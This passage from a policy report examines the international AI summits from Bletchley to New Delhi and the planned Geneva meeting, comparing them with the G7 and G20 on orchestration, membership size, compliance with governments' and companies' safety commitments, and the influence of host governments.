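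In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) said that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all of it. This suggests that British negotiators asked for changes and did not get them. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce.

### The New Delhi Declaration

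Governments had much less to object to in India's text. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Six times, the governments only "take note" of something, such as a charter on wider access to AI. The UN General Assembly treats that phrase as expressing neither approval nor disapproval. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The closest the governments come is to note that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

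The declaration does not mention existential risk or the United Nations either, and it deals with the environment only through AI's demand for energy and natural resources. It therefore largely meets the conditions the United States had reportedly set in Paris. India may have written it with those conditions in mind, or may simply have wanted a text that nearly everyone could accept.

| Text | Issued by | Participants named | Typical wording |
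|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing governments | 28 countries and the EU | "affirm", "encourage" |
| Safety testing statement, 2023 | Britain, as chair | 10 countries, the EU and ten companies | "recognise", "plan to" |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Endorsing governments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "recognize the need", "have discussed" |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Endorsing governments | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "take note", "recognize the importance" |

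The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Like the declarations at the earlier summits, it was voluntary, and the governments that endorsed it agreed to do even less. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, nevertheless saw the endorsements as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures.

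After the summit, the number of endorsers rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later with the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part, so almost 30 are missing from the list. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had endorsed the Paris statement, are also missing.

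People expected the declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains an almost identical draft that had reached the EU's member states by 10 February. India probably needed the extra day to collect endorsements. Governments could also have spent it arguing about the wording without changing it, and no public record shows which happened.

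Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave for refusing the Paris statement. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance and barely touches on security. The government may have objected to the Paris statement's support for a UN dialogue on AI governance, which the New Delhi text leaves out. It may also have found it easier to endorse a declaration that the United States had accepted, although Downing Street had denied the year before that the American position influenced its decision.

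### The political cost of refusing

The United States and Britain publicly refused to endorse the non-binding Paris statement, rather than endorsing it and then ignoring it. This suggests that they expected endorsement to have some political effect.

Refusing to sign did Britain modest harm. The fact-checking charity Full Fact issued a statement the same day, now published as *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Two weeks later a member of Parliament asked about the damage to Britain's reputation. The subject came up again in the House of Lords in July, and Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to a peer to repeat the official reasons more than five months after the summit. Britain kept its place in the series, and France played down the declaration, which made the refusals look less serious.

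The consequences of refusing to sign also depend on who refuses. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Their absence received far less attention than Britain's, which had founded the series. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other Bletchley countries refused to sign, but the list doesn't show whether a government refused or sent nobody with the authority to endorse.

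The United States may even have benefited from rejecting a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Trump administration opposed diversity programmes and climate policies at home, so its supporters could welcome the refusal. This still supports the view that these texts have political meaning, since supporters would have no reason to welcome the rejection of a meaningless document.

A government does not necessarily face consequences for endorsing a text and then breaking its promises. In Seoul, governments agreed to identify the levels of risk from advanced AI that would count as severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Transformer pointed out that the draft Paris statement did not mention these thresholds. The final statement did not mention them either. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, whereas the two refusals to sign were headline news.

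### Private talks at very large summits

Bletchley was small enough for ministers to have a fairly confidential discussion. CSIS says Britain limited attendance to 100 people, and that having more than 1,000 in Paris made consensus harder. New Delhi had 600,000 recorded participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026).

Two leaders can talk in private even at a crowded summit. Vance held separate talks with Macron and with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, according to DW. A large summit may even make such meetings easier, since it brings more leaders to the same city.

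A host can also restrict access to some sessions. The New Delhi summit was the first to admit people without an invitation. Yet Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that civil society groups were not included in the main discussions on the day the heads of the technology companies attended.

Private talks between two governments are less useful for problems that involve many. Those problems need a confidential discussion in which all the leaders hear the same thing, but larger groups find it harder to keep a discussion private. For example, word soon got out that Vance, whatever his reason, had left the official dinner in Paris just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak (Worldcrunch).

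A host that wants many governments to endorse a text has to show them the draft, so it cannot easily keep the wording secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each government receiving a draft has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* governments is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 governments, 25% for 28 and 60% for 90. In reality, an unpopular draft is more likely to leak than a bland one.

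A host could combine a large public event with a closed session for about a dozen leaders, like the one on Bletchley's second day, but it would have to decide which countries to leave out. The Bletchley session excluded 18 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the declaration, and a session of that size in New Delhi would have excluded more than 100 of the countries taking part.

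## How a forum without staff carries out its decisions

A forum with no staff cannot audit a bank or test an AI model. For work that no single national ministry can do, such as checking whether twenty countries' economic plans fit together, the G20 turns to organizations with the experts and contacts it lacks. It cannot give these organizations orders, so it has to win their cooperation, an arrangement political scientists call orchestration.

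### How the G20 enlists other organizations

*Orchestration by design* (Viola 2015) describes a chain of three parties. The orchestrator sets a goal, and an intermediary with the right skills does the work. The target is the party whose behaviour is meant to change, usually a government but sometimes a bank or another company. The intermediary is free to refuse, whereas under delegation states keep formal control over their agent and can, for example, withdraw the task.

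The Mutual Assessment Process, which G20 leaders set up in Pittsburgh in 2009, is an example. The leaders had promised to pursue strong, sustainable and balanced growth, but their national plans might conflict. For instance, every government might be planning to recover by exporting more than it imported, which is impossible for all of them at once. The leaders asked the International Monetary Fund to help them compare their plans. The Fund's staff combined the figures, looked for policies that contradicted each other and estimated the joint effect on the world economy. They also developed benchmarks for spotting imbalances, and in 2011 reported on seven countries that had exceeded those benchmarks. The staff recommended corrections, and each government decided whether to follow them.

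The Fund said it was helping in response to a request that it "may choose to accept or decline". It was unlikely to refuse, because the G20 governments hold most of the votes on its board and had just agreed to greatly increase the money it could lend. The Fund also had something to gain. According to Viola, its handling of the Asian crisis in the 1990s had badly damaged its standing, and it kept its central position after 2008 largely because the G20 endorsed it and gave it work.

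Leaders sometimes have to strengthen a body before it can do what they need. The Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999, had a small staff and little authority. In 2009 the G20 leaders turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate. They later asked it for rules on banks so large that their failure could endanger the financial system. They also endorsed its principles on bankers' pay, meant to discourage excessive risk-taking. Viola argues that such endorsements make governments more likely to cooperate with regulators, because a leader who has accepted a rule in front of the others comes under pressure to keep it.

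The OECD has done similar work on tax. In 2013 G20 leaders endorsed its plan to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. The OECD delivered a package of measures two years later and then invited countries outside both the G20 and the OECD to help carry them out. More than 140 countries and territories eventually joined.

A request about accounting went less well. In Pittsburgh the leaders asked the International Accounting Standards Board and its American counterpart, both private bodies, to agree on a single set of global standards by June 2011. The two boards took the request seriously and sent the G20 joint progress reports. The leaders repeatedly extended the deadline, but American companies still use American standards. Viola doubts that the American board ever wanted to adopt the international ones.

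### What orchestration needs

A forum without staff most obviously needs a capable organization to enlist. Financial regulation had many by the late 1990s. Viola thinks there were so many, each with its own specialists and little overall coordination, that the G7 created the G20 partly to bring them together. A forum in a field with no experienced organizations would have to build one first.

The forum and the intermediary must also want roughly the same thing, since neither can force the other. The governments do not have to agree on everything. After 2008 the G20 countries all wanted safer banks but disagreed about how strict the rules should be, and Viola thinks this disagreement is why they chose orchestration. If they had agreed more closely, they might have created a powerful new regulator. Orchestration let them ask existing bodies for proposals, adopt the ones they liked and drop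 the rest with little bureaucratic trouble.

Leaders also have to check the intermediaries' work. The G20 usually asks for a report in time for its next summit, which gives the intermediary a deadline and governments an occasion to respond. The theory Viola was testing predicted that organizations would orchestrate more when their member states supervised them less. She found the opposite in the G20, where the leaders make up the organization and supervise everything themselves.

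Even a report delivered on time may not change what governments do. Leaders at the Pittsburgh summit also promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, and asked the OECD, the World Bank and two energy organizations to analyse them. The organizations reported as requested, but worldwide fossil fuel consumption subsidies exceeded a trillion dollars in 2022, when energy prices were very high. *Steering global energy governance* (Downie, 2022) notes that people have often described the G20 as able to steer other organizations in fields such as energy, although very little research had examined these relationships in energy.

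Viola also takes seriously the argument that orchestration may be a convenient way to avoid stricter regulation. Each G20 summit adds new requests, and other organizations may put off their own work while waiting for a signal from the leaders. Her modest defence of orchestration is that it suits governments that want some influence over international rules without giving anyone power over themselves, and that it may be all they can agree on.

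### The bodies around the AI summits

The AI summits' closest equivalent to the IMF's work for the G20 is the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to support Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, in producing it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out the same month as the New Delhi summit. Updates also appear between editions, so the work continues when the host changes.

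Governments asked for the safety report and nominated experts to advise on it, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in. They summarize research without recommending policies or telling any government that its rules are inadequate. The IMF, by contrast, told seven countries that their economies were out of balance. Avoiding such criticism probably helps countries that disagree about regulation support the same report, but it also leaves them with nothing specific to answer at the next summit.

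The institutes that test AI systems are more loosely connected to the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recounts that the Seoul Declaration called for a larger network of these institutes. Nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes. Members have jointly tested the same models to find out why different laboratories get different results.

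Each institute answers to its own government, which funds it and can close it or change its task. A summit declaration can encourage the institutes to cooperate but cannot assign them work. In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues recommended that the summits keep in regular contact with the network and the United Nations. They proposed coordinating meeting dates and sharing information, which suggests that this was not yet routine.

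The OECD is more experienced than the institutes, but its clearest assignments on AI have come from other forums. The G20 based its AI principles on the OECD's in 2019. The G7 later asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD launched a reporting system for this a few days before the Paris summit. The OECD also sends people to the AI summits and has a representative on the safety report's advisory panel, but neither of these is an assignment.

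| Body | Work on AI | Who controls it | Link with the summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarizes research on risks and safeguards | Independent chair and writers | Summit governments requested it, and editions appear before summits |
| Network of testing institutes | Compares methods of testing models | The government behind each institute | Leaders encouraged it in Seoul |
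| OECD | Sets principles and collects company reports | Its member countries | Takes part as a guest and adviser |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence for all UN members | Independent experts, under a mandate from the General Assembly | No formal link |

The summits therefore do not direct any of these bodies. Governments commissioned the safety report and gave the institutes political support, which is a mild form of orchestration. The G20 cannot command the IMF either, but it asks the Fund specific questions and expects answers at a specific meeting. An AI summit could do the same, for example by asking the institutes to report on whether companies' safety tests are reliable. The network could refuse, but most of its members belong to governments that would have helped write the request.

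The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, covers some of the same topics as the safety report, so governments may have to decide how much effort to put into each. *The Governance Shift* argues that a network of institutions needs a central actor to be effective, as the G20 became in finance. The AI summits have not clearly gained that position, and the G7, the OECD and the United Nations all do their own AI work without waiting for direction from a summit.

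### Why size matters

Informal organizations tend to be small. Those in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset have 24 members on average, compared with 37 for formal organizations. About 81% of the informal ones have 40 members or fewer, and only 4% have more than 100, compared with 13% of formal organizations.

Vabulas and Snidal give two reasons why informal organizations tend to have few members. These organizations are mainly places for discussion among states that want similar things, and a larger group is likely to contain more disagreement. Informal organizations also lack the administrative capacity to coordinate many members. A secretariat can collect comments from ninety governments, find out which objections are serious, and follow up with the countries that have not replied. Without one, the host's officials have to do this on top of organizing the event.

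The table shows roughly how the burden grows if every participant speaks for an equal share of a three-hour session. Participants include the EU and, where it took part, the African Union.

| Group | Participants | Possible pairs | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 8 | 28 | 22.5 |
| G20 | 21 | 210 | 8.6 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 | 406 | 6.2 |
| Paris statement | 60 | 1,770 | 3.0 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 91 | 4,095 | 2.0 |

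A group of *n* participants contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so New Delhi, with about three times as many endorsers as Bletchley, had ten times as many pairs that could disagree. Most pairs never need to negotiate directly, since countries often share a position or let a neighbour speak for them. Two minutes is still only enough time for a prepared statement, not an argument.

The Bletchley summit, with 28 countries, was only slightly larger than the average informal intergovernmental organization. The group of 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text is larger than the great majority of these organizations. If all of the roughly 118 countries that reportedly took part in New Delhi counted as members, the series would be among the largest 4%.

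The economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs offers a general way to think about this problem. It defines a club as a group that shares something and can keep outsiders away from it. Each new member of a swimming club helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded. The club should stop growing when the extra crowding would harm existing members more than the newcomer's contribution would benefit them.

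At an AI summit the host pays most of the bill, so an extra country does little to reduce anyone else's costs. Its other contributions depend on the subject. Only a few countries have companies that build the most powerful models, so a deal to limit those models would gain little at first from a sixtieth signatory. A plan to spread access to AI would gain more, because each new country adds people who could benefit and knowledge of what they need. The best group size may therefore differ greatly from one task to another. Velasco and colleagues proposed a two-track scheme along these lines, with a core group for advanced AI and a wider one for AI in the public interest.

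The main argument for a large summit is legitimacy. A small group of rich countries may agree easily, but other countries have less reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. The Global Network Initiative notes that more than 80% of the world's people live in the countries it calls the Global Majority, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It credits New Delhi with bringing their needs into the programme, but complains that wider participation has given researchers and civil society groups little influence over the decisions, so wide participation does not guarantee legitimacy.

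A related weakness of small forums is that their decisions affect countries they exclude. Viola suggests that the G20 finds agreement easier partly because it leaves out states that might want stricter regulation or more development aid.

The G20 makes up for its small membership by working through larger bodies. A request from its 21 participants can reach about 190 countries through the IMF. The AI summits have the reverse arrangement, since around ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text but the testing network began with ten members. More endorsers give the text more political weight without adding staff to the network's institutes. A country that signed the declaration but has no testing institute of its own cannot expect the network to examine a model on its behalf.

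### How researchers score the G7 and the G20

Compliance means that participants do what they promised. The best-known attempt to measure it in the older forums comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto and its sister group for the G20. After each summit, the researchers list the commitments in its documents, meaning statements that members will take some action that others can later check. A recent G7 summit may produce several hundred. The researchers then choose about twenty covering the main subjects on the agenda and look for evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit.

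A member scores +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work still in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it committed to. The formula 100 × (*s* + 1)/2 converts the average score *s* to a percentage.

Suppose that five of the G7's eight participants (the seven countries and the EU) fully keep a promise, two partly keep it and one ignores it. Scoring these results as 1, 0 and −1 gives an average of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, which converts to 75% on a scale from 0 to 100%. This percentage is easy to misread, because only 62.5% of the participants fully complied. If all eight made a start and none finished, the score would be 50%.

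On this scale, the G7's long-run average is roughly three-quarters and the G20's is a little over 70%. Recent scores for both forums have mostly been above 80%. These are high figures for promises that nobody can enforce. In an earlier study of the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels put compliance at only about a third. They used a different method and looked at harder targets, such as growth and inflation, which governments do not fully control.

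High compliance may only mean that the promises were easy. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that if governments use a treaty to promise only what they were going to do anyway, they will nearly always comply, but the treaty will have achieved very little. Keeping 60% of ambitious promises could therefore be worth more than keeping 95% of trivial ones. This applies even more strongly to summit communiqués, because sherpas have months to remove anything that would embarrass their leaders.

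The choice of commitments also affects the result. The researchers pick twenty out of several hundred to reflect the agenda, which is reasonable because a random sample would include many minor points. But the score may be too high or too low for the rest. Governments may also keep commitments that are clear enough to score more or less often than vague ones.

A government may keep even a demanding promise for reasons unrelated to the summit. A minister who has already secured money for a vaccine programme may offer it as the country's contribution to the communiqué. The researchers would record full compliance, although the government would have funded the programme anyway. Measuring the summit's effect would require estimating what the government would have done without it, which is much harder than finding out what it did. The Toronto scores are therefore more useful for comparing subjects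 or countries than for judging how much the G7 and the G20 change their members' behaviour.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

The AI summits have no equivalent series of scores. The closest substitute concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, each company was also to publish a safety framework explaining how it would keep these promises.

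The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded all sixteen when the deadline passed. It found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI among the ten that had not publicly fulfilled all the commitments.

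Its letter grades were less favorable than this count. Anthropic received the highest, a B-minus, and six companies received an F. A company could publish everything it had promised and still receive a mediocre grade, because the Midas Project also judged the content. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

The tracker mainly measured what companies had put in writing. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would have done badly, while one that published a good framework and ignored it might have done well. The result is therefore limited evidence about safety, but it is a fair test of the promise to publish, because that promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether a document existed.

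Compliance improved somewhat after the deadline and then stalled. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. By then the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the Paris summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still listed twelve companies in December, or 60% of signatories. The eight signatories without a published framework included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

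METR also found that nine frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight gave conditions for stopping its development. The Seoul promise covered all three. Comparing METR's lists shows that only six companies, 30% of the signatories, had all three in writing ten months after the deadline: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

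*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper found that the frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

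The scores reflect how demanding the frameworks are more than how well companies complied with the Seoul text. Nobody in Seoul promised to manage AI as strictly as a nuclear power station, so a score of 18% does not mean that the typical company broke 82% of its promises. The paper says that low scores may be natural in such a new field, and that a company adopting all the best practices found among its competitors would score 54%.

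None of these assessments can establish whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that outsiders often cannot tell and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, cites a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary promises, in which the companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting their models from theft.

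The objection that some actions would have happened anyway applies here too. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* says that the Seoul commitments drew on existing frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the commitments did not prompt those three. They are more likely to have prompted the frameworks that appeared in the weeks before the Paris deadline, including those from Meta and Amazon, although those companies may also have been preparing for new laws.

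The promises have also had an effect that the trackers did not measure. Bengio said at the time that governments would have to add regulation to the voluntary commitments, and some have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give regulators a safety framework. A Californian law requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. Lawmakers there and in the EU have thus supplied part of the enforcement that the summit lacked. This was only loosely orchestration, because the summit did not ask them to do it, but Velasco and colleagues name the EU code as an initiative that built on the summits' commitments.

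### The governments' own promises

Nobody has tracked the governments as closely as the companies. The Global Network Initiative wrote after the New Delhi summit that no framework existed to track progress from one summit to the next. Partnership on AI has promised to do some of this work, but governments have given it no authority to demand information from them.

A rough version of the Toronto method can be applied to four early promises. The Toronto researchers score each government separately, but the public record is too thin for that here, so this version gives one score for the whole group.

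| Promise | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 (Bletchley) | Governments met in Seoul that May | +1 |
| Support a scientific report (Bletchley) | Two full editions by February 2026 | +1 |
| Invest in public testing of AI models (Bletchley, second day) | Eight of the ten countries and the EU joined the testing network | 0 |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before Paris (Seoul) | The Paris statement did not mention them | −1 |

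The average is 0.25, or 62.5% on the Toronto scale. Each score is debatable. Some governments in the testing network have spent far more than others, and work on thresholds may have continued in private. The choice of promises matters even more, since leaving out the promise to meet again would reduce the result to 50%. That promise was easy to keep, because Britain named South Korea as co-host of the next meeting on the day it published the declaration.

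## Dependence on the host government

Governments kept their promise to meet again after Bletchley because South Korea agreed to host them. Every AI summit has depended on one government to host it, choose the subject, send the invitations and take charge of the declaration. Political scientists have a theory about what a government can do with these powers, but they have tested it mainly on the European Union.

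### The theory of the chair

Governments guard their authority closely, yet they routinely let one participant run a negotiation. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) attributes this to problems in talks among many governments that a chair can help solve. A chair manages the agenda when there are too many subjects and no agreed order for discussing them. The chair also looks for compromises, because governments may miss a deal that everyone could accept if each hides what it would settle for. If the group needs somebody to speak to outsiders, the chair represents it.

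The chair gains two advantages from this work. Governments tell it in confidence what they cannot accept, so it soon knows more about their limits than any other participant does. It also controls the procedure, including when the group meets, who speaks and whether everyone works from a single draft, which the chair usually writes. Tallberg assumes that chairs will use both advantages for themselves as well as for the group.

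A host can help governments reach a deal and also steer it towards its own preference. Suppose two governments are negotiating a promise to test AI models, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. The first would accept anything from 4 upwards and the second anything up to 6. Both exaggerate, so the first insists on at least 7, the second refuses to go above 3, and a deal seems impossible. A host that has heard the real limits in private knows that anything from 4 to 6 would work. It can propose 6 if it likes strict rules or 4 if it doesn't, and both governments will accept. It cannot get 8, because the second government would refuse.

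The host's influence also depends on other governments' trust. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, a study of chairs of global climate negotiations, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) argue that a chair can mediate only if the negotiators agree to it, which they do when they think the chair is competent and acting in good faith. Governments may stop confiding in a host with an obvious agenda of its own.

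Hosts also vary in skill. *The 'power of process'* compares the 2009 UN climate summit in Copenhagen, which broke down, with the one in Cancún a year later, which reached agreement. It argues that countries' power and interests had hardly changed, and that better management by the host government and the UN explains much of the difference in outcome. With only two summits, other causes are hard to rule out. Governments may have been readier to compromise in Cancún because Copenhagen had failed so publicly.

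The strongest evidence for Tallberg's theory comes from the EU, where member states took turns chairing negotiations and used the position to shape the results. Tallberg (2009) accepts that the EU is unusual and asks how far its experience applies elsewhere. An important difference here is that the EU's presidency works with a large permanent secretariat.

### What changes without a secretariat

Without a secretariat, nobody has the job of putting last year's unfinished business on this year's agenda, so the host can drop it without explaining why. The host's private knowledge of what each government wants also becomes more valuable. In a formal organization, officials who have attended for years share that knowledge and can brief the next chair, whereas an AI summit host's officials can keep what they learned to themselves. The host also has more control over the draft if no neutral office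 can offer another one.

Secretariats also help chairs. Tallberg points out that chairs draw on secretariats' technical knowledge and procedural advice, and that some secretariats have whole departments for legal questions. A host without this help has more freedom but may be less able to use it. Velasco and colleagues note that the first AI summits benefited from their hosts' expertise in advanced AI, and that later hosts may have less of it. A host that knows less than its guests may rely on them, or on companies, for ideas. The lack of a secretariat therefore gives the most power to governments that already have capable staff.

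### How the G7 and the G20 restrain their hosts

The G7 presidency rotates in a fixed order, so each host later attends summits hosted by the other members. A host that ignored their priorities could expect the same treatment in return. Most of the host's work also carries over from earlier presidencies. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, preparations often involve more than 60 meetings of ministers and working groups in a year. The host coordinates these meetings, but the officials who attend have their own plans and remember what they agreed last time. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, can object to a draft long before the leaders see it.

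The G20 added its troika in 2011, according to SAIIA, a South African foreign-policy institute, but members doubt that it does enough. Twenty of the 21 members answered a survey for the South African presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), and three-quarters of them thought the G20 had become less effective over time. They blamed geopolitical tension, an overly broad agenda and weak continuity from year to year. Some wanted the three troika countries to agree on joint objectives, but many warned that this must not take away each presidency's right to set its own agenda. Members want more continuity, but each also expects to host one day and wants to be free to make its own choices when it does.

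The G20 shares control more firmly in its anti-corruption group, where the presidency co-chairs with another member and the work follows two-year action plans that outlast any one host's term. Nearly 60% of members named these plans among the G20's most effective tools, and several thought other groups could copy the method.

### The American G20 presidency of 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency after boycotting South Africa's summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) describes how emerging economies had held the presidency for the previous four years and used it to set the agenda. The United States quickly dropped most of South Africa's work on African development in favour of deregulation, energy supply and "super intelligence", the White House's term for advanced AI, according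 to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). South Africa had held 25 ministerial meetings, while the American calendar listed five. SAIIA counts four working groups, down from more than 20.

The inherited ministerial tracks therefore did little to restrain the host, which could decline to call the meetings. Many members may not have minded, since most had told the G20 review that they wanted fewer working groups. *Global Risks and G20 Opportunity* (2025), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued that a narrower agenda could help the G20 concentrate, but warned that the forum would lose credibility if developing countries no longer had a strong part in setting that agenda.

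The treatment of South Africa was much harder to defend as an efficiency measure. Trump announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit. According to Castanet's *Trump says he's barring South Africa from participating in next year's G20* (2025), he complained that South Africa had refused to hand the presidency to an American embassy representative, whom it considered too junior to receive it from President Cyril Ramaphosa. He also repeated the claim that white Afrikaners face violent persecution, which South Africa rejects as baseless.

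News Ghana's *Trump Bars South Africa from Miami G20 Summit* (2025) calls South Africa's exclusion the first of a founding member. As the previous host, South Africa also belonged to the troika, so the United States shut out one of the two countries meant to link its presidency with the years on either side. The G20 has no treaty that South Africa could have invoked. Ramaphosa said he would not organize a boycott, and in January 2026 his government withdrew from G20 activities for the year. It expects to return under the British presidency, which a spokesman described as resuming "normal programming" in Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025).

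The leaders' summit is due to open in Miami on 14 December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised a "concentrated group" after complaining that the G20 had become "basically the G100", but the official website lists 34 participants: 19 states (including Poland, which is not a member), the EU, the African Union and 13 further guests. The heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations are not invited because the White House decided to invite only the leaders of sovereign nations, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). G20 members had broadly agreed in the review that these organizations should stay involved. The heads of the Fund and the Bank attended the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, so the working relationship has not ended.

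Other governments had more influence over texts than over invitations. China withheld its support from four paragraphs of the Asheville statement. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the African Union publicly objected to South Africa's exclusion, but the invitation list did not change. Sherpas were discussing a first draft of the leaders' declaration in October, and the summit will show how much of the American agenda other governments accept.

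Events also widened the agenda. In September the United States convened a meeting on Ebola at which donors raised $2.9 billion in cash and supplies, although health was not one of its G20 themes. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* predicts that leaders will raise other subjects on the sidelines whatever the host prefers.

The fixed term may be the most effective limit on a host's power. Britain has the next presidency and can invite South Africa and revive working groups without US permission.

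### How the themes of the AI summits changed

An AI summit host inherits no ministerial tracks and no members entitled to attend. The table is based on Velasco's account of the first three programmes.

| Summit | Main themes | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, AI Safety Summit | Safety of the most advanced AI | First meeting |
| Seoul, AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Much the same participants |
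| Paris, AI Action Summit | Public interest, work, innovation, trust and global governance | Over 100 countries represented |
| New Delhi, AI Impact Summit | Access to AI and the needs of developing countries | Open to people without an invitation |
| Geneva, planned | Innovation and trust | Mainly ministers instead of leaders |

The series changed least at Seoul, where Britain was still co-host and leaders and ministers continued to meet in separate sessions. France made the largest change in Paris, where safety became part of one of five workstreams. India, which had co-chaired Paris, kept the French summit's breadth and size at its own. Co-hosting seems to preserve a summit's format more reliably than its subject, though three handovers are too few to be sure.

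As the host changed, each of the four summits still produced a declaration for governments to endorse, companies still attended, and the scientific report continued to appear. The report has its own chair and writers, who do not change with the host. The promise to work on thresholds for severe risk had no such team, and it was absent from the next summit's declaration.

The host has more control over the draft at the AI summits than in the G7. Governments that dislike the text can refuse to endorse it, as two did in Paris, but they cannot stop the host from publishing it. A host that wants as many endorsements as possible still has to write cautiously, as India did.

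### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland expects the core of the 2027 summit to cost about 6 million francs, which is modest compared with earlier summits, and wants companies to pay part of it. The Swiss newspaper Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that the government gave up the idea of a meeting of heads of state and government because of the cost. The government will instead mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI. One host's budget decision has thus lowered the political level of the series for at least a year.

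The communications ministry leads the preparations with the foreign and economics ministries, under the overall direction of Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists her tasks as helping to shape the content, bringing in senior people from Switzerland and abroad, and suggesting possible results. Her years at CERN, where many governments pay for shared research, are good preparation. She will have to rely on persuasion, because she has no authority over the other governments.

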